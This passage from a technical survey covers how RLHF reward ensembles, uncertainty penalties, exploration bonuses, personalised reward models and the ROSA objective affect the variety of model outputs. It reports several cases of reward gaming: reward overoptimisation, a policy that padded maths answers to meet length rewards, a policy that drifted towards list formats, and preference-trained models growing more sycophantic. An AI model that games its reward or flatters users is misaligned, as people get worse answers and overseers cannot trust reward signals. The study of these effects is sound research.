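Optimism, which rewards uncertainty, wouldn't necessarily increase variety. Suppose two unusual stories have the same mean reward, but their standard deviations are 0.3 and 0.4. Under the normal formula at β = 0.1, the optimal policy prefers the more uncertain story by about 33 to 1. It still strongly favours one story, but now the one whose scores vary more across the reward models. Optimism could restore balance if the reference model produced the unusual story rarely enough, but the bonus would offset that rarity only by luck.

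Pessimism might also sometimes help variety. A mild penalty can cancel a small lead, as λ = 0.5 does in the table. A penalty could also keep the policy from converging on one exploit, such as a stock phrase that a single reward model overrates.

### What researchers have measured

A search found no studies that train a policy with a reward ensemble or an uncertainty penalty and then report how varied its outputs are. The hypothesis about pessimism therefore rests on the formula and on indirect evidence. *Using Reward Uncertainty to Induce Diverse Behaviour in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) includes pessimistic ensembles as baselines, but that comparison concerns robustness to noisy judges on mathematics problems.

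The ensemble studies tested for overoptimisation, in which the learned reward keeps rising while true quality falls. Coste and colleagues used a reward model with 7 billion parameters in place of human raters. It labelled the training comparisons for much smaller reward models, and in some experiments they flipped 25% of the labels to imitate inconsistent raters. They then optimised against the small models and checked the results with the large one.

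In best-of-n tests, which keep the highest-scoring of many responses, ensembles improved final quality by up to about 30% with clean labels and 75% with noisy ones. With noisy labels, using the ensemble's mean score still led to overoptimisation, but using the minimum score or penalising variance did not. Under PPO training, these last two methods reduced overoptimisation, and adding a small KL penalty of 0.01 prevented it. A single reward model needed a penalty of 0.2, which noticeably lowered output quality.

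Coste and colleagues present the smaller KL penalty as an advantage, but it could reduce variety. Cutting β from 0.2 to 0.01 makes every score gap count twenty times as much in the exponent. An ensemble might offset part of this effect by shrinking some gaps, but nobody seems to have tested this.

The measurements of disagreement fit the first half of the hypothesis. With noisy labels, the variance among reward models grew about 2.5-fold during training on the mean reward, but only about 20% under a variance penalty with λ = 0.1. The penalised policy kept producing responses that the reward models scored similarly. It may have avoided bad answers, good unusual answers, or both.

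*Uncertainty-Penalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Diverse Reward LoRA Ensembles* (2024) suggests that an uncertainty penalty may discourage unfamiliar outputs "whether these outputs are high-quality or low-quality". In its summarisation experiments, the penalty eliminated overoptimisation and improved quality as judged by a stronger reward model, but the policy's score on the learned reward fell. This is the closest support for the hypothesis, but it is only a proposed explanation for the change in scores.

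Later designs have the same aim. *Probabilistic Uncertain Reward Model* subtracts a multiple of the estimated uncertainty from each reward; the stated purpose is to keep the policy where the reward model is confident. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) builds caution into the reward model itself through adversarial training, which lowers the scores of responses selected from a policy while still fitting the human comparisons. One question in the paper is whether developers could then optimise the policy greedily, without any regularisation. Doing so would also remove the KL penalty, which protects against a policy that always gives its top-scoring answer.

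### Errors that reward models share

An uncertainty penalty works only where the reward models disagree. To find out when they do, Eisenstein and colleagues pretrained five versions of the T5 language model from scratch at each of three sizes and fine-tuned each version five times, which gave 25 reward models for each task and size. Their accuracy on familiar data was nearly identical. But when two models with different pretraining each picked the best of 16 responses, their picks differed more than half the time for summaries and assistant replies alike. A random seed may therefore partly determine which good answer a policy learns to favour.

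Ensembles whose members had different pretraining worked better than ensembles that differed only in fine-tuning. In best-of-n summarisation with the largest reward models, the pretraining ensembles won 90% of comparisons against the starting policy, compared with 87.3% for fine-tuning ensembles and 85.3% for single models. The mean was usually the best combination rule or close to it, and the minimum was generally worse than the alternatives. This weakens the case for strong pessimism, although *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* favours the minimum.

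Even the better ensembles failed when all their members made similar mistakes. In the preference data, about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected assistant replies were lists. After training on the ensemble's mean score, the policy wrote roughly half of its replies as lists. Summaries doubled in length and copied more from the source text. In a separate task that rewarded factual accuracy, summaries became shorter and left out numbers.

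Eisenstein and colleagues explain that ensembles can estimate uncertainty well near the boundary between good and bad responses but tend to underestimate it far from the training data, where the models can all extrapolate in the same wrong direction. The hypothesis about pessimism therefore needs narrowing, since a penalty would remove unfamiliar answers only when the reward models' scores for them differ. If every model scored an unfamiliar format too highly, the penalty wouldn't remove it, and the policy could converge on it. The list experiment used the mean rule, so it doesn't show how much a variance penalty would have helped.

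### Exploration bonuses

Optimistic methods for language models are mostly used in iterative training, in which developers repeatedly collect comparisons of the policy's latest responses, refit the reward model and train the policy again. Sampling an uncertain response is useful because human feedback on it improves the reward model. New comparisons should also reduce the uncertainty, so the bonus for uncertainty fades and the policy moves on to other responses. With a fixed ensemble, the uncertainty remains and the policy can settle on the responses that earn the bonus.

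Because estimating uncertainty takes a lot of compute at this scale, several methods try to achieve optimism indirectly. They train the reward model to fit the comparisons, with a bonus for raising the highest value that the policy's objective can reach. *General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF* (Li, Oh and Li, 2025) proves that the theoretical form of this bonus doesn't change the resulting policy under the usual KL penalty. The highest value is β log Z, and the reward model can raise it by adding a constant to every score for a prompt, which changes neither the predicted comparisons nor the optimal policy. For several related penalties, the paper shows that the bonus favours responses the reference model already gives often. Practical versions of these methods contain approximations that avoid the problem.

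One version of the bonus grows as the policy assigns less probability to the reference model's typical responses. It applies only to responses that lost their comparison, so that preferred responses keep gaining probability. The bonus therefore uses rarity under the reference model as a substitute for uncertainty.

Li and colleagues tested three versions of the bonus over three rounds of training, using a reward model instead of human raters. The policies produced more responses that were improbable under the reference model. With a Llama model and the usual KL penalty, the win rate against the base model rose from 73.1% to between 74.3% and 75.0%. But variety hardly changed. The share of distinct two-word sequences was 0.2700 without the bonus and between 0.2694 and 0.2738 with it. Li and colleagues describe the outputs as more diverse, but the largest gain is 1.4%, and this measure can't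 detect new ideas. They also calculated it over all sampled responses together, which could hide a change in the variety of answers to a single prompt.

Results were stronger in mathematics. On problems whose correct answers the reference model rarely found, training with the bonus raised average pass@16 from 56.9% to between 61.9% and 62.8%. A program can check those answers, so the reward is reliable when exploration finds a rare correct one.

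*Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning* (2025), also about mathematics, gives an answer that the policy has already produced $N$ times for a question a bonus proportional to $\sqrt{1/N}$, capped at 1. The bonus at $N = 4$ is half the bonus at $N = 1$. This discourages the policy from settling on one novel answer, but it requires a program that can recognise repeated answers, which is much harder for stories than for numbers. *Epistemic Uncertainty for Test-Time Discovery* (2026) rewards disagreement among several adapted copies of the language model, but aims to find the single best solution.

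The clearest gains in variety on open-ended tasks come from a bonus unrelated to reward-model uncertainty. In *Curiosity-Driven Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Sun, Chai and colleagues (2025) train a small network to predict how the policy's next token (a word or word fragment) will change the internal representation of the text. The prediction error serves as extra reward and shrinks as similar contexts recur. The policy receives this bonus only when it picks a token other than its most probable one, which happens about 20% of the time. When every token received the bonus, one model's summaries had similar variety but a reward-model score of 0.88 instead of 0.95.

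Sun and colleagues trained four small models to summarise and to follow instructions, then drew ten responses per prompt. For Gemma-2B's summaries, the share of distinct word sequences was 0.404 before reinforcement learning, 0.213 after ordinary training and 0.284 after training with the bonus. Average similarity in meaning, which is lower when responses are more varied, was 0.538, 0.702 and 0.672 respectively. The bonus therefore recovered about 37% of the lost variety in wording but only 18% of the lost variety in meaning. Across the four models, it recovered 6% to 18% of the lost variety in meaning for summaries and 17% to 48% for instructions.

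The loss in quality appears small. Reward-model scores never fell by more than 0.03 relative to ordinary training, and some rose. These scores came from the same reward models used in training, but GPT-4 also gave all four curiosity-trained models higher scores on MT-Bench, a separate set of chat questions. Raising β from 0.05 to 0.075 also increased variety but lowered reward. At each setting, the curiosity bonus gave more variety than ordinary training.

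Sun and colleagues also asked two of the models to continue 1,817 story openings. The curiosity-trained versions wrote more varied stories on all four automatic measures, including one of similarity in meaning. The test didn't measure the quality of the stories, so it doesn't show whether the extra variety made them worse.

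## Can the reward depend on who is asking?

If half of readers love heist stories and the other half love ghost stories, one score per story can't suit both groups, even if the reward model accounts for uncertainty. A reward model that also takes the reader as an input can score the same story differently for each group. Some researchers infer a description of each user from a few past choices. Others score a response separately for several attributes or groups of people and then combine the scores.

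### Inferring a user from a few choices

*Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning* (Poddar, Wan and colleagues, 2024) introduced variational preference learning (VPL), which gives the reward model a list of numbers $z$, called a latent, that represents a user's tastes. Training finds the description of tastes that best predicts people's choices, without anyone labeling the tastes in advance.

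Suppose a reader has compared eight pairs of texts. A frozen language model turns each text and its prompt into a vector, and a small network merges the two vectors for each pair. An attention layer then combines the eight results into a normal distribution over latents, $q(z \mid D)$, where $D$ is the reader's set of comparisons. To score a new response $y$, the reward model draws a $z$ from this distribution and outputs $R(y, z)$. If the reader prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$, training minimises

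$$-\mathbb{E}_{z \sim q}\left[\log \sigma\big(R(y_1, z) - R(y_2, z)\big)\right] + \gamma\, \mathrm{KL}\big(q(z \mid D) \,\|\, p(z)\big)$$

The first term is the Bradley-Terry loss with $z$ added. The second term, weighted by γ, keeps each reader's distribution close to a shared prior distribution $p(z)$. This KL term applies to descriptions of users and is separate from the KL penalty on the policy.

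To train a policy, VPL draws a $z$ from the prior, gives it to both the policy and the reward model, and rewards responses that score well for that $z$. When a known reader sends a prompt, the system infers $z$ from their stored comparisons and passes it to the policy with the prompt. A new reader must first answer a few questions. Poddar and colleagues trained such policies only for simulated navigation and robot tasks. For language, they tested only the reward model.

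Both language datasets use simulated users. In the first, two groups agree that birds are the best pets and rabbits the worst, but disagree about cats and dogs. The second draws on UltraFeedback, a public dataset with separate scores for helpfulness, honesty, instruction-following and truthfulness. Each user judges responses by one of these attributes, and the encoder receives two to eight of that user's comparisons.

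Poddar and colleagues tested VPL on two users, keeping only the pairs on which the users disagreed. A reward model without user information can match only one user on each pair, so its accuracy stays near 50%. VPL reached 75%. This shows that VPL's latent carries useful information, but the benefit would be smaller on ordinary data, where people often agree. When trained on a single user's preferences, VPL scored 77.2% and the ordinary model 77.0%.

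VPL's reward model can also learn to ignore the latent $z$. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Swap-guided Preference Learning for Personalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, reversed all of a simulated user's choices and checked whether the inferred latent changed. In failed runs it didn't. The reward model already sees the full prompt and response, so it can fit the data moderately well without $z$, and the encoder then infers the same latent for every user. With four user types, this happened at all three values of γ they tried. To prevent this, they add a training term that pushes users with opposite choices towards opposite latents.

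The table gives the percentage of comparisons each model predicted correctly. The first three rows come from Poddar and colleagues, who used GPT-2, and the last two from Kim and Kim, who used Llama-3.1-8B.

| Test | Single score | Distributional | VPL | Swap-guided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pets, cats against dogs | 63.3 | 70.6 | 100 | not tested |
| Two user types | 49.8 | 49.6 | 74.8 | not tested |
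| Four user types | 53.5 | 52.9 | 61.5 | not tested |
| Two user types, later study | 62.6 | 62.7 | 62.7 | 63.7 |
| Four user types, later study | 57.4 | 57.7 | 57.1 | 62.2 |

The single-score model gets 62.6% in the later two-user test. It would be unlikely to score that high if the users disagreed on every pair, so the two studies probably prepared the data differently, and their figures aren't directly comparable.

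In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained a language model whose responses depend on the user and tested it on real people. They started from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and ratings that participants had given two years earlier. For each participant, they learned weights for combining shared components into ten vectors, which the system inserts before the prompt. For unknown users, the system uses a generic set of vectors fitted to everyone's preferences. The method is a personalised form of DPO, so it has no separate reward model.

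In the follow-up, 530 participants from 52 countries chatted with four models without knowing which was which. They preferred the personalised model to the original Llama and to versions with personal information in the prompt. But a model trained on everyone's pooled comparisons did almost as well. The preference data was two years old and participants' tastes may have changed, so personalising with newer data might give a larger advantage.

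### Scoring attributes or groups separately

Wang, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts*, built ArmoRM, the one-number-per-attribute model that Dorka used for comparison. A language model reads the prompt $x$ and the response $y$, and a linear layer outputs 19 scores, such as helpfulness, correctness and verbosity. As in Dorka's model, a gate weights the attributes based on the prompt alone. The final reward is

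$$R(x, y) = \sum_i g_i(x)\,\big(r_i(x, y) - \lambda_i\, r_{\text{verbosity}}(x, y)\big)$$

The weights $g_i$ are nonnegative and sum to one. Raters tend to score long answers highly on everything, so each $\lambda_i$ is just large enough to remove the correlation between attribute $i$'s score and verbosity.

ArmoRM's gate can give more weight to safety for a risky prompt and to helpfulness for a mathematics question. But a story prompt gets the same weights for every user, because the gate has no information about the user. To personalise ArmoRM, developers would have to give the gate a description of the user or let users set the weights.

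Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, train a separate reward model for each group of people. They choose the number of groups in advance and alternate between assigning each person to the reward model that best predicts that person's choices and retraining each model on its assigned people. With two groups of simulated users, this procedure sorted everyone correctly after four rounds. The policy then maximises

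$$\min_u \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[R_u(y)] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

where $R_u$ is the reward for group $u$. At each step, training finds the group with the lowest average reward and updates the policy in that group's favour.

The aim is to protect minorities from the majority amplification described earlier. When one group outnumbered the other ten to one, an ordinary reward model predicted 72% of the larger group's choices but only 42% of the smaller group's. With groups of equal size, it predicted 67% and 70%. Policies trained with the ten-to-one reward models won only 45% to 46% of comparisons against the starting model when judged by the smaller group's preferences. MaxMin-RLHF policies won 56% to 60% of these comparisons, with no loss for the larger group.

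Part of this gain comes from group balance. An ordinary policy trained on equal groups had corresponding win rates of 52% to 54%, which reduces the advantage of MaxMin-RLHF to between 2 and 8 points. The tests used 50 prompts, so each win rate has a standard error of about 7 points. *MPO* (2025), a paper on combining policies after training, raises practical objections about unstable training and the resources that several reward models require.

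The table traces what each system does with a prompt.

| Design | What it stores about users | What the policy receives | What an unknown user gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| VPL | A few comparisons per user | Prompt and $z$ | Questions to answer, or a $z$ drawn from the prior |
| PRISM-X | Mixing weights per user | Prompt and the user's vectors | The generic vectors |
| ArmoRM | Nothing | Prompt | The same policy as everyone else |
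| MaxMin-RLHF | One reward model per group, for training only | Prompt | The same policy as everyone else |

### Different answers for different people

A policy that depends on the user can give varied answers across a population and still give each person the same answer every time. For a given latent $z$, the optimal policy follows the same formula as before, with $R(y, z)$ as the reward, so small score gaps still become large differences in probability for each user.

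Conditioning on the user can reduce the variety that one person sees, because individuals are more consistent than crowds and their score gaps are therefore larger. Suppose 60% of readers favour heist stories, 40% favour ghost stories, and every reader picks their favourite kind in 95% of comparisons. Without user information, the heist story wins 59% of the time. At β = 0.1, with equal reference probabilities, the optimal policy produces the heist story about 38 times as often as the ghost story. For a known heist fan, the reward model learns the 95% figure instead, and the ratio rises to about six trillion to one.

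A variant of VPL would soften this effect. Bradley-Terry scores can have very different scales for different latents, which interferes with training one policy for many users, so Poddar and colleagues also tried replacing each score with the predicted chance of beating a sample of other outputs. If the sample contained the two stories equally often, the heist fan's scores would be 0.725 and 0.275, and the odds would fall to about 90 to 1. They made this change to improve performance in the control tasks, not to increase variety.

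The usual tests of variety don't measure differences between users, since they sample many answers to one prompt with no information about who is asking. Work on personalised systems mainly reports prediction accuracy, win rates and user ratings, and a search found no direct measurement of how much a user-conditioned policy's answers to one person vary. In the simulated maze, for example, VPL learned to reach either of two destinations, depending on $z$. The destination varies across users, but a high success rate means that the policy reliably goes to the same one for any given user.

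### Averaging and sampling

Separate scores for each group hold the information needed for variety, but averaging them with fixed weights throws it away. Let $\pi_k$ be the optimal policy for score $R_k$ alone, and let the weights $w_k$ add up to one. The optimal policy for the averaged score is then

$$\pi_{\text{avg}}(y) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{\sum_k w_k R_k(y)/\beta} \propto \prod_k \pi_k(y)^{w_k}$$

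Because the separate policies are multiplied together, an answer that one of them almost never gives is unlikely to survive. A system that picks one score at random for each response, with probabilities $w_k$, has a different output distribution:

$$\pi_{\text{mix}}(y) = \sum_k w_k\, \pi_k(y)$$

Here an answer needs a high probability under only one of the policies.

In this made-up example, group A likes heists, group B likes ghosts, and both fairly like a story about a haunted bank. The reference probabilities are equal and β is 0.05. The last three columns give each story's share of the output when both groups' weights stay at one half, when the system picks one group for each response, and when it draws group A's weight at random between 0 and 1.

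| Story | Group A | Group B | Fixed weights | One group picked | Random weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heist | 1.0 | 0.2 | 11% | 50% | 37% |
| Ghost | 0.2 | 1.0 | 11% | 50% | 37% |
| Haunted bank | 0.7 | 0.7 | 79% | under 1% | 26% |

Averaging produces one dominant answer, which is neither group's favourite. Picking a group keeps both favourites but almost never produces the compromise. Random weights produce all three stories because each is best for some range of weights.

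MaxMin-RLHF also optimises a weighted average. By a standard minimax argument, its best policy is the best policy for some fixed set of group weights, which depend on which groups are worst off and not on their size. The weights are equal in this example because the groups are symmetric, so the haunted bank again takes 79%. Without that story, MaxMin-RLHF would split its output evenly between heists and ghosts, even if the reference model favoured heists nine to one. It can therefore add variety when no compromise exists. This is less certain with many prompts, because the objective averages each group's reward over all of them. The policy could favour group A on some prompts and group B on others, giving only one answer to each prompt.

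Chakraborty and colleagues tested this compromise on film reviews, simulating a majority that wanted positive reviews and a minority that wanted short ones. Ordinary training produced positive but long reviews, whereas MaxMin-RLHF produced reviews that were both positive and short, so the same kind of review served both groups.

Sampling the latent or the weights at generation time requires a policy that accepts them as input, and training such a policy on many reward functions raises further problems. With VPL, the system could draw a fresh $z$ from $q(z \mid D)$ for each response. That distribution should be wide for a user who has made few choices and narrow as they make more, so responses would vary less as the system learned about the user. But *SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs* (2025) sets the variance to zero when evaluating a version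 of VPL, which gives each set of comparisons one fixed latent.

Sampling latents from the prior would cover the whole population's tastes if the prior matched the latents of real users. But Poddar and colleagues set γ to 0 in the UltraFeedback experiments, so training did not push the two to match, and a random sample might not represent any plausible reader. Reusing the latents of training users would avoid that problem.

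The closest evidence that this kind of sampling works comes from methods that need no new reward model. *Intent Factored Generation* (2025) first samples a short summary of the answer at a high temperature (which makes sampling more random), then writes the answer at a lower one, and reports more variety in meaning. *Where You Inject Diversity Matters* (2026) varies the outline before writing. On creative-writing prompts, this raised GPT-5-mini's variety, as rated by a language model, from 4.96 to 8.71, while quality went from 8.59 to 8.73. A developer who only wants ten different stories may therefore not need a reward model that uses information about the reader.

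### How many choices does each person have to supply?

Most people will never compare dozens of responses to personalize a chatbot. Kim and Kim concede that supplying comparisons can burden users and may seem pointless to them. Separate models for each person also perform poorly when trained on little data. *EXACT* (2026) reports a test in which ten people from the original PRISM dataset each got their own reward model, trained on about 20 pairs. Average accuracy ranged from 50% to 59% across three base models, compared with 50% for random guessing.

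The usual reply is that people can share most of what the model learns. VPL trains one encoder on everyone, so a new user only has to supply enough choices for the encoder to infer a latent variable representing their preferences. *P-GenRM* (2026) needs three past choices, but it writes out an evaluation before scoring, which takes longer than producing a number directly. Kang (2026) proves in *Personalized Alignment Revisited* that a varied population makes individual tastes efficient to learn, as long as its members' preferences cover every direction of taste that could change the best response.

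VPL can also select the comparisons that are most informative about $z$. In the control tasks, this gave the same performance with half as many questions. Longer question lists protect against careless answers. In the language tests, VPL still beat the single-score model after the researchers reversed a quarter of the users' answers. When they reversed half, the answers carried no information and the advantage disappeared.

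Ma, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Personalized RewardBench*, tested reward models on questions about the arts, lifestyle and society, using pairs of responses in which only one met the user's stated needs. VPL scored 58%, 67% and 67% in the three areas, compared with 59%, 58% and 61% for an ordinary Bradley-Terry model trained on the same data. The dataset has only one question per user, so they had to adapt methods designed for several.

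The best result in any area was 75.9%, from Gemini-3-Flash, which received no user profile in the main test. Part of its success may come from picking the response that was better overall. Human raters gave the chosen responses 4.9 to 5.0 out of 5 for helpfulness and the rejected ones 4.3 to 4.6, so a model could often pick the right response without knowing anything about the user.

### Stereotypes and flattery

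A system that has seen few of someone's choices may guess their preferences from their nationality, age or job. *Whose Norms?* (2026) compares language models' answers to prompts with and without a description of the person. On average, descriptions slightly improved the match with real people's answers for India and the United States, made almost no difference for Brazil, and tended to worsen the match for the United Kingdom and South Africa.

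VPL and MaxMin-RLHF learn from people's choices instead of demographic labels, which removes one source of stereotyping. However, MaxMin-RLHF still assigns each person wholly to one group, and VPL can interpret a new user's choices only through patterns learned from earlier users. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (2026) tracks uncertainty about each user's position among shared preferences, so a few choices need not fix that position too firmly. Participants in PRISM-X favoured methods that ask for their preferences over methods that infer them from demographics, chat history or psychological profiles.

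Flattery is harder to avoid because users often reward agreement. Poddar and colleagues acknowledge that a personalised model could become sycophantic or adapt to someone with harmful aims. They suggest, but didn't test, using the latent distribution to spot unusual users, returning to shared values on sensitive questions, and letting developers list topics on which the model shouldn't personalise.

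Kirk and colleagues found that preference training made models more sycophantic, more inclined to seek a relationship with the user, and wordier. They report this for fine-tuning generally, including on preferences pooled across users, so removing the user's identity from the reward wouldn't be enough to prevent flattery. They also warn that these traits could be harmful in the long term, though participants rated them highly in short conversations. A personalised policy could give someone seeking advice on a contested question the same agreeable opinion however many times they ask.

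## What changes when a model is trained on several reward functions at once?

If developers average the scores of readers with different tastes, the policy settles on the story with the highest average. *Using Reward Uncertainty to Induce Diverse Behaviour in Reinforcement Learning* proposes ROSA (Randomized Objectives, Set Actions), a way to train a single policy to keep producing different readers' favourites without information about the reader. ROSA draws a reward function at random, samples several responses to the prompt, and counts only the response that scores highest under that function. The reward functions can represent different readers, different interpretations of a vague request, or different estimates from an uncertain reward model.

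### Averaging compared with taking the maximum

Let ρ be a distribution over reward functions. Averaging over ρ leaves one score per response, however many functions there are, so without a KL penalty a policy that always gives one answer is optimal. ROSA instead uses

$$J_{\text{ROSA}}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{y_1, \dots, y_n \sim \pi}\,\mathbb{E}_{R \sim \rho}\left[\max_{i} R(y_i)\right]$$

Suppose one reward function gives 1 to heist stories and 0 to everything else, another does the same for ghost stories, and their weights are 0.7 and 0.3. Averaging scores a heist story at 0.7 and a ghost story at 0.3, so the best policy writes only heists. Under ROSA with n = 2, that policy still earns 0.7, because a second heist story adds nothing. A policy that writes a heist with probability $p$ and a ghost story otherwise earns

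$$0.7\left[1 - (1-p)^2\right] + 0.3\left[1 - p^2\right]$$

The brackets are the probability that a pair contains at least one heist and the probability that it contains at least one ghost story. The expression peaks at 0.79 when $p = 0.7$, compared with 0.75 for an even split.

The optimum is mixed only if there are several reward functions and a group of at least two samples. With a single known reward function, a policy that always gives the highest-scoring answer can't do better by sampling more.

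Nishimori, Parmas and colleagues (2026), in *Emergence of Exploration in Policy Gradient Reinforcement Learning via Retrying*, study the same objective, which they first proposed in a 2022 preprint. They aim to make game-playing agents try more actions. In their simplest example, the first of two options gives a reward with probability 0.75, and otherwise the second does. An agent with one attempt should always pick the first option, but an agent with two or more attempts should mix them.

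### How much of the output each function gets

The general result assumes $m$ reward functions, each of which gives 1 to its own distinct answer and 0 to all others. If function $i$ has weight $\alpha_i$ and the policy gives its answer with probability $p_i$, the objective is $\sum_i \alpha_i\left[1 - (1-p_i)^n\right]$. A little extra probability on answer $i$ adds value at the rate

$$n\,\alpha_i\,(1-p_i)^{n-1}$$

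For n = 1 this rate is just $\alpha_i$, so all the probability should go to the answer with the largest weight. For larger n the rate falls as $p_i$ grows. The best policy moves probability between answers until the rates are equal for every answer it uses, which gives

$$p_i = 1 - (k-1)\,\frac{c_i}{c_1 + \dots + c_k}, \qquad \text{with } c_i = \left(\frac{1}{\alpha_i}\right)^{\frac{1}{n-1}}$$

Only the $k$ answers with the largest weights receive any probability, where $k$ is the largest number that keeps every share positive. The table applies the formula to two sets of weights.

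| Group size n | Weights 0.7 and 0.3 | Weights 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100%, 0% | 100%, 0%, 0% |
| 2 | 70%, 30% | 67%, 33%, 0% |
| 4 | 57%, 43% | 51%, 38%, 11% |
| 8 | 53%, 47% | 41%, 35%, 24% |

The shares match the weights exactly when there are two functions and n = 2, but not in general. In small groups, the rarest taste can disappear altogether, and in large groups the shares move towards equality. A developer who wants 10% of stories to suit a 10% minority would have to choose n and the weights together. When all the weights are equal, the shares are equal for any n of at least 2.

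These shares don't depend on the reference model, because the objective has no KL penalty. Adding one brings back some of the reference model's bias, but less than under ordinary training. Suppose the reference model writes nine heist stories for every ghost story and the two reward functions have equal weight. Averaging the functions gives both kinds of story the same score and leaves that ratio unchanged. With ROSA at n = 2 and β = 0.05, the optimal policy writes heist stories about 55% of the time.

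### How the update assigns credit

For each reward function $R_k$, ROSA gives response $y_i$ the credit

$$A_i^{(k)} = \max_{j} R_k(y_j) - \max_{j \neq i} R_k(y_j)$$

The credit $y_i$ receives under $R_k$ is zero unless $y_i is the single best response in the group, in which case it equals the difference between its reward and the second-highest reward. Training multiplies each credit by the function's weight, adds up the results, and raises the probability of each response in proportion to its total.

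A group might contain one heist story, one ghost story and two dull stories. With weights of 0.7 and 0.3, the heist story earns 0.7 and the ghost story earns 0.3. If one of the dull stories were a second heist story, the two heist stories would tie and earn nothing, while the ghost story would still earn 0.3. Common answers therefore lose credit when they are duplicated within a group, without anyone having to measure how similar two responses are.

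Ties also slow learning when groups are large. With equal weights, the objective drops most steeply around its optimum when the group size n is about twice the number of functions. For four functions, the curvature is 2 at n = 2, about 10 at n = 8 and under 0.2 at n = 32. *Using Reward Uncertainty to Induce Diverse Behaviour in Reinforcement Learning* therefore suggests keeping n below twice the number of functions. It also tests a softer version that replaces the maximum with an average weighted towards the higher rewards, so a second good response still earns some reward. For equally weighted functions with yes-or-no rewards, the paper proves that an even split remains optimal whenever each further success adds something, but less than the one before.

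### What the experiments found

One test uses two reward functions that cancel exactly. The researchers trained a tiny transformer to continue a prompt of three integers with five more. One function gave +1 if all five had the same parity as the last prompt integer, −1 if all five had the opposite parity, and 0 if they were mixed. The other reversed the signs. The average reward was therefore zero for every response, and a policy trained on it did no better than the untrained model. Adding a diversity bonus to the averaged reward didn't help. With groups of 16, ROSA reached about 50% accuracy from one sample and covered both kinds of answer as the number of samples grew. The cancellation makes this an unusually hard case for averaging. A single reward for any unmixed answer would have restored the learning signal, though not the balance between the two kinds.

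In another test, Gemma 2 2B, a small chat model from Google, was trained on 7,500 math problems with four equally weighted reward functions. Each gave 1 only if the answer was correct and its length fell in a given range: up to 400 characters, 400 to 1,600, 1,600 to 4,000, or more than 4,000. Each group had eight responses. After training on the average of the four rewards, the model mostly gave answers of 400 to 1,600 characters. ROSA's policy produced answers in all four ranges and solved as many problems overall as the model trained on the average.

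Two sample answers show how little extra length can add. Both simplify the same expression with complex numbers, one in 196 characters and the other in 4,245. The long answer reaches the result early, then repeats the calculation several times between general remarks about complex numbers. The reward functions targeted different lengths but not different methods of solution, and the policy learned to pad.

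The test closest to an uncertain reward model also used mathematics problems, each with eight judges. A judge gave a score of 1 to any response that matched its own target answer, but only six, three or one of the eight had the right target, depending on the setup, and the policy wasn't told which. ROSA performed better than averaging the scores and better than two pessimistic rules, which used the lowest score or the mean minus the standard deviation. A ROSA policy trained on these noisy judges also did better on AIME 2025, a set of harder competition problems, when it was allowed several attempts.

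The pessimistic rules are weak baselines in this design. One rule uses the lowest score, which is always zero because a wrong judge and a right judge never accept the same answer, so the policy has nothing to learn from. The other subtracts the standard deviation from the mean. If three of the eight judges are right, the correct answer has a mean of 0.375 and a standard deviation of 0.48, so this rule scores it at about −0.11, below an answer that no judge accepts. Reward models that give graded scores and mostly agree would be a fairer test.

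The optimum formula doesn't explain ROSA's advantage over averaging when six of the eight judges are right. Suppose the two wrong judges have different targets and the policy can learn both. Averaging follows the majority, so its best policy always gives the correct answer. ROSA's best policy divides its answers among the targets, giving the correct one about 85% of the time with groups of two and only 44% with groups of eight. The measured advantage probably comes from the training process, since wrong targets may be hard to predict from the problem.

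A simpler simulation had six reward functions, with weights from 0.1 to 0.3, that preferred different points on a line. Averaging the rewards with a small entropy bonus (extra reward for spread-out probabilities) converged on the points preferred by the functions with the most weight. A large bonus covered more functions' preferred points but also put probability on points that no function favoured. ROSA covered every function's preferred points roughly in proportion to that function's weight. The formula predicts a similar pattern for six separate answers and groups of eight, with weights of 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 giving shares of 25%, 20% and 12%.

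### Does the variety cost any reward?

*Using Reward Uncertainty to Induce Diverse Behaviour in Reinforcement Learning* claims that ROSA adds diversity "without sacrificing expected reward". That is true when the functions have equal weight and each accepts a different answer. If one function accepts a heist story and the other a ghost story, both stories average 0.5, and so does any mixture of the two. The four-length experiment has the same structure, because every correct answer satisfies exactly one of the four functions.

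With unequal weights, ROSA lowers the average reward of a single response. At weights of 0.7 and 0.3, always writing a heist gives an average reward of 0.70. The optimal ROSA policy for n = 2 gives 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3, or 0.58, and the one for n = 4 gives 0.53. Readers who see only one story are therefore less likely to get a favourite, though those who see several are more likely to.

With graded rewards, another drawback of ROSA is that it can produce fewer compromises. In the earlier example, heist fans scored a heist at 1.0, a ghost story at 0.2 and a haunted-bank story at 0.7, while ghost fans reversed the first two scores. Averaging the rewards without a KL penalty produces only haunted-bank stories, with a mean score of 0.70. ROSA with n = 2 produces 37.5% heists, 37.5% ghost stories and 25% haunted-bank stories. The mean score of one story drops to about 0.63, but the better of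 two stories scores 0.81 on average. With n = 4, the share of haunted-bank stories falls to about 8%.

The maximum also favours risky options. Nishimori and colleagues compare an option that always gives a reward of 2 with one that averages 1 but sometimes gives much more. If the second gives 10 one time in ten and nothing otherwise, the optimal policy for two attempts picks it about 31% of the time. Similarly, a story that a tenth of readers love and the rest find worthless could make up a large share of the output.

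### Random weightings and lists of answers

Bahlous-Boldi, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Vector Policy Optimization*, build their reward functions from parts of a single task. A program may pass some tests and fail others, for example, so its reward is a list of numbers $r(y)$ instead of one total. Vector Policy Optimization (VPO) draws random weights $w$ that sum to one, with every weighting equally likely, and scores a set of answers $S$ by

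$$R(S) = \mathbb{E}_{w}\left[\max_{y \in S} w^{\top} r(y)\right]$$

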